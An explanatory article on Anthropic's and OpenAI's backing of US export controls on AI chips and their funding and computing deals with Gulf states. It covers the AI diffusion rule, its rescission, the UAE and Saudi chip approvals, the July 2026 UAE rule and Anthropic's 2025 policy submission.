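# AI labs' support for chip export controls and their deals with Gulf states

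## Why chips, Gulf money and the two labs are connected

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, have urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips away from authoritarian rivals, especially China. These chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, train and run the most capable AI models. Both companies have also taken money from state funds in the Persian Gulf monarchies, and OpenAI is to be the main customer of a very large computing site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

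Two Anthropic publications show the tension between its warnings about authoritarian governments and its Gulf funding. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May on competition with China, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party", because AI will soon be powerful enough for them to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion and listed among its significant investors MGX, an AI investment firm linked to the state of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's leading emirate. OpenAI is in much the same position, since MGX was one of the main backers of its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), a critical essay on the region's turn to American technology.

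The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* accuses Anthropic of a double standard. The charge is hard to assess, since a company can want chips kept out of China without having promised to refuse an investor from Abu Dhabi. Export controls and Gulf investment are connected through compute, the total computing capacity available for training and running AI models. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on compute at $1.25 billion a month or more. The Gulf states have money to invest, and they want chips whose export the US government controls.

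### Why compute matters and how Washington restricts it

A lab trains a model by running a vast number of calculations over its training data, and the model needs more calculations for every answer it gives a customer. Anthropic's May paper attributes most of the historical gains in AI capability to the use of more compute, and adds that researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because its Chinese competitors are weaker without chips, but the paper also cites leading Chinese labs that name scarce compute as a chief constraint on their progress. Soliman (2026), writing from outside the industry in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, similarly argues that only a handful of firms and countries have the supply chains, money and expertise to make the best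 chips and keep the largest data centres running.

The supply chain for AI chips relies on few firms, and much of it is American. Nvidia and AMD design the chips in the United States, as Google and Amazon do for their own data centres. Production depends on a few more firms, among them TSMC in Taiwan, the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese factories cannot get the most advanced of those machines. An analysis Anthropic cites puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chip output at 4% of Nvidia's. US export law applies to American technology abroad, so it can cover a processor made in Taiwan to an American design.

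The US government can restrict China's access to chips, but it can do little about China's skilled researchers, plentiful data and cheap electricity. Anthropic's head of national security policy told a Senate hearing that access to chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the US in AI (Chhabra, 2025).

An export control is a US rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. An export licence allows a seller to send a certain quantity of a product to a particular buyer for a stated use. BIS can attach conditions, such as security requirements for the site or limits on who may use the machines. According to Phenomenal World, in November 2025 BIS licensed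 Saudi Arabia to acquire up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units, and the Commerce Department cleared tens of thousands more for the Abu Dhabi site that OpenAI is to use.

The US has changed how strictly these rules apply to the Gulf more than once. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers of access, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. In July 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington welcomed a US decision to move his country to the "A5" export control group, which consists mostly of close American allies (Al Otaiba 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*).

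The controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, as Anthropic's paper points out. It cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could in principle serve a Chinese customer in the same way, unless its licence conditions prevented it. A policy aimed at China therefore also has to deal with third countries, including friendly ones.

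### What the Gulf states offer and what they want

Oil and gas have given the Gulf monarchies two things that AI companies are short of, capital and electricity. A December 2024 estimate put data centres' share of US electricity use at 4.4%, and projections have it reaching 12% by 2028. Soliman expects energy, more than chips, to become the main limit on AI, and considers the Gulf the most viable region for turning chips into working data centres quickly. It has land available and lies between Europe, Asia and Africa, which shortens the distance that data must travel. Projects there can presumably also get permits quickly because the rulers control the land, the utilities and the ministries.

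However, the Gulf states have announced much more capacity than they are expected to have by 2030. Soliman counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), but puts the expected capacity of data centres across all six Gulf monarchies in 2030 at 3.3 gigawatts. Cooling is another problem in a desert. Saudi data centres consumed 15 billion litres of water in a single year.

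In return, the Gulf governments want a source of income and influence that will outlast oil. Phenomenal World argues that two decades of Gulf investment in American technology companies brought little technology or productive capacity home. The governments now want to have the chips in their own countries, develop their own models and products, and supply computing to other countries.

Washington's terms have included political alignment. Under President Biden, Commerce Department officials persuaded G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, to give up its holdings in Chinese technology firms and remove Huawei chips from its data centres. The break with China was only partial, because G42's stake in ByteDance went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi state vehicle, and the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

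### Who controls the money

Three Abu Dhabi institutions appear repeatedly in the labs' deals. Mubadala is a state-owned investment company and one of the emirate's largest sovereign wealth funds, which invest surplus government revenue. Abu Dhabi runs most of its AI ventures through G42, an AI and cloud company founded in 2018 that is building the site for OpenAI. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 launched MGX to invest in AI. MGX, which Soliman describes as a $100 billion firm, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

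Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs both G42, which builds the country's data centres, and MGX, the fund that buys into American labs. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, and The Intercept describes him as Abu Dhabi's intelligence chief. A lab that takes MGX's money is therefore dealing with the UAE's security establishment, whatever rights the shares carry and even if MGX behaves like any other investor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Sheikh Tahnoon a "dear personal friend", according to Phenomenal World.

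The main institution in Qatar is the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), its sovereign wealth fund, which has invested in Anthropic and xAI. QIA also backs Qai, a national AI company launched in December 2025 that plans $20 billion of AI infrastructure with the investment firm Brookfield.

Humain is Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman established it in May 2025, and the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns it, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025). Humain has invested in xAI, but Semafor's June 2026 tally of Gulf stakes does not list it as a shareholder in Anthropic or OpenAI.

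### Why these governments count as authoritarian

*Freedom in the World 2026*, a report by the American non-profit Freedom House, scores countries on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, each worth up to 4 points. It rates all four countries listed below as "Not Free" for 2025.

| Country | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 7 | 18 | 25 |
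| UAE | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| China | −2 | 11 | 9 |

China's political rights score is negative because Freedom House can deduct points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory. The United States scored 81, its lowest since these scores began in 2002, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

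The UAE bans political parties, and seven hereditary rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026) reports that the emir holds all executive and legislative power and ultimately controls the courts. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* describes an absolute monarchy that relies on pervasive surveillance and the criminalisation of dissent. All three states are clearly authoritarian in any ordinary sense of the word, although by the figures above the UAE and Qatar, but not Saudi Arabia, are somewhat freer than China.

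The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* also lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention, censorship and the repression of people in other countries by the UAE, and says the UAE government took no credible steps to punish the officials responsible. The department's *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* had a longer list, which included political prisoners and unlawful interference with privacy. The 2024 edition found no significant change in the UAE during the year, and Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025) found that the department had dropped several standard categories of abuse from its reports, so the shorter list is not evidence of progress. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) reported that the authorities had arbitrarily detained at least five Shia foreign residents since the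 American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026.

Surveillance is the part of this record most relevant to AI companies, and reports have linked G42 to it. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was secretly using a messaging app, ToTok, to spy on its users. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tied the app to Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 in a 2020 analysis. In 2025 *Wired* quoted an engineer who had worked at G42 at the time as saying that AI analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for whatever the government considered suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, which brings these accounts together.

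More than one investigation found evidence that the app served state surveillance, but the detail about AI comes from one engineer. The affair is evidence of what G42's chairman and his government have been willing to do with such technology. Because it predates the current generation of American models, it isn't evidence that they have done the same with Claude or ChatGPT.

### Shares, computing sites and services

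The labs sell shares and AI services to Gulf states and place computing sites in their territory. Critics and defenders often treat these three kinds of deal as one, though each gives the state something different.

Selling shares to a Gulf state fund doesn't require a chip export licence because no chips are exported. The fund gets a claim on future profits and may also get influence, which is why labs stress passive investment, meaning a shareholding with no board seat, veto or special access to technology. The argument that nobody should strengthen autocrats clearly applies to such a sale, but the argument that China must not obtain advanced chips hardly does. A lab also cannot fully control whose money it takes. According to Phenomenal World, Sanabil, a subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has backed the investment firms Coatue and Insight Partners, both of which appear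 in Anthropic's May 2026 announcement. It is unknown whether any Saudi money reached Anthropic through these firms.

A computing site does put chips in the country. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, needs American licences, and both arguments apply to it. The host government has jurisdiction over the building and controls its power supply, and Washington has to trust the operator to prevent the chips from being diverted or used by forbidden customers. The site also faces a military risk, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during the 2026 war. Soliman plays down this danger, arguing that operators can move computing work elsewhere. That argument is more persuasive for everyday cloud services than for a cluster of this size, because few other sites could take over its load.

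Selling AI services means giving a government or its companies the use of a model, usually over the internet. The chips can stay in the United States, so the lab's terms of use, rather than a chip licence, have to limit what the customer does with the model. AI services and computing sites sometimes overlap. Phenomenal World reports that data centres in Saudi Arabia now run OpenAI's most advanced open models, which OpenAI lets others download and operate themselves. The public evidence about Anthropic is weaker. The Intercept examined internet address records and found that G42 and MGX had both configured their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. These records suggest that both are customers, but do not show how much their staff use Claude, or for what.

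## How US rules on chips for the Gulf changed

Gulf buyers have needed American licences for advanced AI chips since 2023, when the Biden administration extended its controls on China to countries from which chips might reach Chinese users. Officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips in foreign data centres or importing them through shell companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), G42 broke with its Chinese partners as a result of months of talks over these licences, in which it also agreed to work with Microsoft in return for Nvidia chips. Microsoft and the administration both considered the deal a success. However, officials thought repeating such talks country by country would take far too long, so BIS wrote the AI diffusion rule to replace much of the case-by-case work with standard limits.

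### The AI diffusion rule

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy American chips almost without restriction. Tier 3 covered China, Iran, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes, which could buy practically none. Tier 2 covered the remaining 150 or so countries, including the Gulf monarchies, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

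BIS set the limits for Tier 2 in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Each country could import 790 million TPP, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington, according to *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, equates the basic allocation to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. BIS would normally approve licence applications until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. The allocation had to last from 2025 through 2027.

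A buyer in Abu Dhabi would have had four ways to get chips, or the use of them:

| Route | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Counts towards the UAE's allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | About 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| Ordinary licences | 49,901 for the whole country through 2027, or about 100,000 with a government agreement | Yes |
| A local company with trusted status | Rising each year: about 100,000 (end of 2025), 270,000 (end of 2026), 320,000 (end of 2027) | No |
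| A US cloud company with trusted status | 7% of the company's own AI computing power | No |

The exception for small orders was meant more for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses than for AI developers. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, an official notice to exporters, put the threshold at 26.9 million TPP, far too little to train the most advanced models. Exporters could not use the exception for sales through distributors, and buyers had to notify BIS when they reached the annual limit.

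Large buyers needed trusted status, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called "validated end user" authorisation. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains how this status works using an imaginary company, ABC. When ABC buys chips under ordinary licences, its purchases count against the host country's allocation. Once ABC has trusted status, it gets its own allocation, leaving the country's for other buyers.

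For G42 this would have been the obvious route, though a demanding one. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all had to approve an application, and BIS strongly encouraged applicants to get an assurance from their own government first. G42 would have had to show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers and could protect the chips from theft and hacking. It would also have had to promise not to use them to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. That last condition was unusual in a policy aimed mainly at China, because it concerned what the Emirati authorities themselves might do with the chips.

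American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could apply for a universal version of the status, which would let them build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and Tier 1 countries combined. They could place no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country, so a company with a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 in the UAE. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials wanted American companies to expand abroad without moving the country's computing power to "nondemocratic, nonallied states".

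The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in training, about ten times as many as for GPT-4 and more than any model had used at the time. The control did not cover models with published weights, or closed models weaker than the best open ones. Companies from the US and certain allied countries could send their own weights to most countries under security conditions. An American lab could therefore have run its model in Abu Dhabi, but a Gulf company would have needed authorisation to receive the weights of the most powerful closed models.

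The rule relaxed controls on the UAE in some respects. Any purchase of advanced chips had previously needed a licence, and CSIS judged the country well placed to win trusted status for its companies after the Microsoft negotiations. But the allocations were small for a very large data centre. Because Nvidia's newer chips are much more powerful, CSIS calculated that the country allocation would cover only about 13,200 of its GB300s, and a trusted company's full allocation about 84,400. A 1-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, according to Soliman's memo for the Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). On these figures, G42 could have filled about a sixth of such a site by the end of 2027. To fill it alone, an American company would have had to own more than seven million chips of the same kind worldwide.

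### The arguments over the rule

Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, objected immediately. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He said it covered technology already available in gaming PCs and would not make the United States safer. Oracle objected more strongly, calling the rule the most destructive ever for the American technology industry. The company had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit.

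Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) set out the economic case in more detail. A cloud company that placed 7% of its computing power in each of three large countries would have used 21 of the 25 percentage points it could place outside Tier 1, leaving four for the other 150 or so countries. Brookings also argued that the few companies with trusted status would lobby to keep their privileges and that newcomers would struggle to join them. It expected countries such as Brazil, India and the UAE to invest in supply chains outside American jurisdiction and work more closely with China. CSIS also worried that Tier 2 countries would build on open models, many of them Chinese, because US officials could not withhold them.

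Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule kept the infrastructure for training the most powerful AI systems in the United States and closely allied countries, and also countered circumvention of existing controls. BIS listed weapons development, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the dangers of letting advanced AI spread freely. Anthropic was among the rule's supporters outside the government, though it wanted changes.

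The critics' prediction that buyers would turn to China was not very plausible for the years the caps covered. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and CSIS put Huawei's chips one or two generations behind Nvidia's. A Gulf government that the US turned down in 2025 had nowhere else to buy comparable chips in large numbers. The prediction is more plausible over a decade, because a country that expects to depend on American permission indefinitely has good reason to look for another supplier.

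### The rescission and what it left in force

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was dropping the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) mainly cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had relegated to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and later issue a replacement.

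It had done neither by July 2026, according to the law firm Covington. The diffusion rule therefore remained in the regulations, but BIS mostly enforced the earlier controls. Under those, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to certain groups of countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever that company operates. Poland, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE no longer faced caps. But the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so they had to negotiate with the Commerce Department again.

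On the day of the announcement, BIS also warned about the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. Covington explains that exporting chips for such training may require a licence if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covers some remote use of chips, including chips in the Gulf, but does not cover a Chinese company's training of an ordinary commercial model.

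### Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump was touring the Gulf that week. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres there would get the rest. Over the life of the deal, G42's share would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed it.

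A Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025) gave the same quantities and added that the agreement might run until 2030. G42 would have to build a similar data centre in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. Both reports relied on unnamed sources describing terms that could still change. The negotiators had not yet settled the security requirements or which chips counted as advanced.

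On 15 May, the US and the UAE publicly announced a site for an AI campus but no chip quota. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 was breaking ground on the first gigawatt. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* adds that the two countries would regulate access together and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Saudi Arabia promised to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as part of $600 billion in commitments to the United States.

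David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended this approach by arguing that China was catching up fast and that the country with the most partners would win. The diffusion rule had relied on almost the opposite reasoning, that there was no real alternative to American chips. Sceptics in Washington feared that China would obtain chips from the UAE or use them over the internet. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any more such agreements. Hawkins and colleagues also found officials who questioned whether the US should send advanced AI to Gulf states with poor human rights records at all.

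The chips were slow to arrive. According to TechInformed, BIS issued the first licences under the UAE agreement, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, only after the UAE committed to invest a reciprocal amount in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not say what these were, and Soliman's memo urged it to publish them so that companies would know what Washington expected.

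The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 equal about 133,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion, well over twice the diffusion rule's basic allocation for a country. But they would fill only about 7% of a 1-gigawatt site. If G42 had gained trusted status under the diffusion rule, which the administration had scrapped, it could have bought the equivalent of about 71,000 GB300s by the end of 2026.

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, attributes the delays to disputes within the administration, concern about China and pressure on the UAE to honour its investment pledges. Only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 before July 2026. The article also notes that the November approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon had paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family set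 up with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish that the purchase influenced the approvals.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

BIS made a much larger concession in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face restrictions, one over missile technology and the other over chemical and biological weapons, and put it in the A:5 group of favoured partners.

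Membership of Country Group A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted particular recipients. It relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, which was still in the regulations because nobody had formally repealed it.

| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
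| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | No | BIS intends to review licence applications involving it favourably |
| Everyone else, including Anthropic | No | May apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by the April deadline or reapply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42 by then. The commerce secretary decides on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which had a say in trusted status under the diffusion rule, have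 no formal role in the decision.

Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is accurate for quantities, since the rule sets no cap for the recipients on its list. The article also argues that the change removes limits on China's remote use of Emirati data centres, because BIS had written those limits into licences that G42 no longer needs. This is somewhat overstated, because BIS kept its general restrictions on end uses and end users. An exporter still needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, or to supply chips for training a Chinese model that the exporter knows will serve military intelligence. The argument is stronger for commercial customers, because it is doubtful whether a Chinese firm that rents computing time over the internet counts as an end user of the chips. If it doesn't, the list does little to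 stop it from renting.

BIS justified the change partly by the war with Iran. In the rule, it credits the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign. It also cites decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, the UAE's own export controls, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Just Security likewise thinks the administration wanted to reward a vocal supporter and get stalled investments moving, but found no new Emirati commitments on security and no visible concessions over China or Russia. None of the reasons BIS gave concerns domestic repression. The UAE's armed forces can now buy the chips without a licence, although Freedom House rates the country "Not Free". Under the diffusion rule, G42 would have had to give assurances about human rights to obtain far fewer chips.

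The war helped the UAE win better terms, but it also made the country a worse place to put the chips. Before the fighting, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security estimates that returns would probably fall below those on an American site with a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. When the rule came out, Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March. Still, satellite images suggest that work on the Stargate UAE site has continued.

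## What Anthropic asked the US government to do

Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the AI diffusion rule and make it stricter. It made its case in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it submitted to the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025, about two weeks before companies had to comply. It also asked officials not to pause the rule during revisions, arguing that Chinese firms would use any delay to stockpile chips. The administration dropped the rule two weeks later.

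Anthropic's case depended on its forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive as early as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It also thought the first country to build such systems would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, slowing China by even a few years is very valuable, and drawbacks of the controls that appear only after a decade matter much less.

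### Compute, DeepSeek and offshoring

Anthropic's argument about compute starts from "scaling laws", the finding that a model's performance depends on its size, training data and training compute. Developers have doubled the compute used to train notable models about every six months since 2010, while chip performance has doubled about every two years. Export controls hold China to chips below a fixed level of performance while everyone else buys better ones, so the gap should widen every year.

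Anthropic cited an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that training on the older chips could cost ten times as much by 2027. But at one doubling every two years, a tenfold gap takes more than six years to develop. At that pace, the estimate applies only to a developer limited to chips from about 2020, with no smuggled hardware and no better Chinese substitute.

Anthropic also pointed out that Huawei's 910C chip delivered only half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. This is a real weakness, but China has plenty of electricity. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, later told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. The evidence on production is more persuasive. Only about 20% of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, a rate that had not improved since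 2020.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, was Anthropic's main example of a lab held back by the controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the embargo on high-end chips its main constraint. He said Chinese companies needed twice the computing power of American ones for the same results, and perhaps four times as much after accounting for their less efficient use of data. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of the submission, Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek shows the controls work. That is only partly true, because DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls applied to them, and it came close to the best American models despite the controls. Its example is better evidence that Chinese labs need American chips than that the controls had kept them far behind.

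Anthropic also supported its case with data from the research group Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese labs only threefold. However, the US introduced its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, so they cannot explain the first year of slower Chinese growth.

The submission's other main argument was that, without controls, the United States might depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. The US share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and Chinese firms had come to dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which Americans had developed. Anthropic feared the same would happen to AI infrastructure. Some countries were offering American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build data centres there. Because chips and power-grid equipment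 are scarce, a large data centre built abroad means, in the short run, one fewer in the United States.

Anthropic's source for those offers was a Bloomberg article on the Middle East's race to build data centres. The submission alludes to the Gulf only in this footnote. Its argument does not depend on who governs the host country, so it would apply equally to a site in democratic India. It is also not an argument against Gulf money, since Anthropic welcomed the prospect that countries wanting large amounts of compute would have to invest in American infrastructure to get it.

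### Smuggling and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic defended the rule's worldwide licence requirement as a way to stop smuggling. Chinese firms were setting up shell companies in third countries, and controls that covered only some countries left gaps. As examples of smuggling, Anthropic cited people who had hidden processors in a false pregnancy bump or packed them with live lobsters.

In response, Nvidia's spokesperson accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, *Fortune*). The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win the AI competition, and said China had capable experts at every level of the industry and half the world's AI researchers.

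Nvidia had a point about the pregnancy bump. The source in Anthropic's footnote describes a woman carrying more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary PCs, which have little to do with AI. The lobster case did involve Nvidia graphics chips. Another of Anthropic's examples has a similar problem. It described a "major" operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea, but put their value at $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost about $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, so these can't have been advanced AI chips.

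The best reply to Nvidia is that smugglers don't have to hide a server if they can lie about who is buying it. Anthropic's submission cited Singaporean prosecutors who alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek. Since then, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, a case Anthropic cited in its May 2026 paper. Fortune (2026) described other court records, in which one of three people accused of conspiring to smuggle chips assured another that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. Most of these are accusations rather than convictions, but they make large-scale smuggling much more credible than Nvidia allowed.

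The complaint about motive also applies to Nvidia, which gains if it can sell to more countries. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned Congress that the diffusion rule would force the company to retreat from markets around the world and that Huawei was already stepping in. Anthropic told *Fortune* that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

### The three requests

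Anthropic asked the government to lower the limit on chip orders that needed no licence, provide more money for enforcement, and create a way for secure Tier 2 countries to get more chips.

The limit on unlicensed orders, about 1,700 H100s, was worth roughly $40 million. In its summary, Anthropic warned that people could make several purchases just under the limit to avoid scrutiny. Since the limit applied to each buyer for a whole year, a single company could not have done this by splitting its orders. A smuggler would have needed several companies:

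| Front companies in one Tier 2 country | H100s per year without a licence | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | $40 million |
| 10 | 17,000 | $400 million |
| 30 | 51,000 | $1.2 billion |

Thirty front companies could therefore have imported more chips in one year than the country's basic allocation of 49,901 through 2027. This would have been illegal if the chips were bound for China, but no official would have reviewed the sales beforehand.

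Anthropic wanted the government's End-User Review Committee to choose the new limit by weighing the risk of smuggling against the burden on legitimate buyers, and did not propose a figure itself. Halving the limit would have forced the smuggler to set up sixty companies instead of thirty, a minor obstacle for someone moving a billion dollars' worth of hardware. The request for more enforcement money was probably more important, because BIS would have needed investigators to notice that the companies had the same owners.

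### A way in for the Gulf states

The request about Tier 2 would have loosened the rule for some countries. Anthropic suggested that Tier 2 countries with strong data-centre security and technology controls should be able to get more chips or even move to another tier, for example through an agreement with Washington on preventing smuggling. The rule already doubled the allocation of countries that made such an agreement, but promotion to Tier 1 would have been worth far more.

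Anthropic wanted stricter terms for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, such a country would have to sign an agreement to:

- align its export controls with those of the United States;
- take security measures against smuggling and against remote use of its computing power by China;
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

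Stargate UAE would have roughly 500,000 chips, about ten times the 50,000 at which Anthropic's proposed conditions would apply. But Anthropic named no maximum for a country that met those conditions.

The UAE could plausibly have met the condition on export controls, which BIS later praised. The condition on the Chinese military would have been harder to meet. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that the UAE and China kept up military ties and close economic relations in other sectors, and quoted an expert who expected the Gulf states to keep hedging between the US and China. Much would have depended on whether Washington looked only at the companies receiving chips, such as G42, or at every Emirati company with a Chinese military partner.

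The submission does not use a country's form of government as a criterion. All three of its conditions concern China, and an absolute monarchy could meet them without changing how it treats its own citizens. The diffusion rule went further by including a human rights condition for trusted status. Anthropic supported the rule as a whole but did not discuss that condition or ask BIS to extend it to governments. Within days of filing the submission, the company told *Fortune* that export controls would help "the values of freedom and democracy" shape AI, but it had proposed no test of those values for countries that wanted chips.

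### Later statements on chips

In July 2025 Anthropic welcomed most of the White House's AI Action Plan but objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market, and the administration had blocked its sale there that April. No Chinese chip could match the H20's memory speed, although Huawei already made chips with more raw computing power. Memory speed matters because a chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory as it generates an answer. It had become more important because the newest models did better when they used more computation on each problem. Anthropic added that selling the H20 would not distract the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from building its own chip industry.

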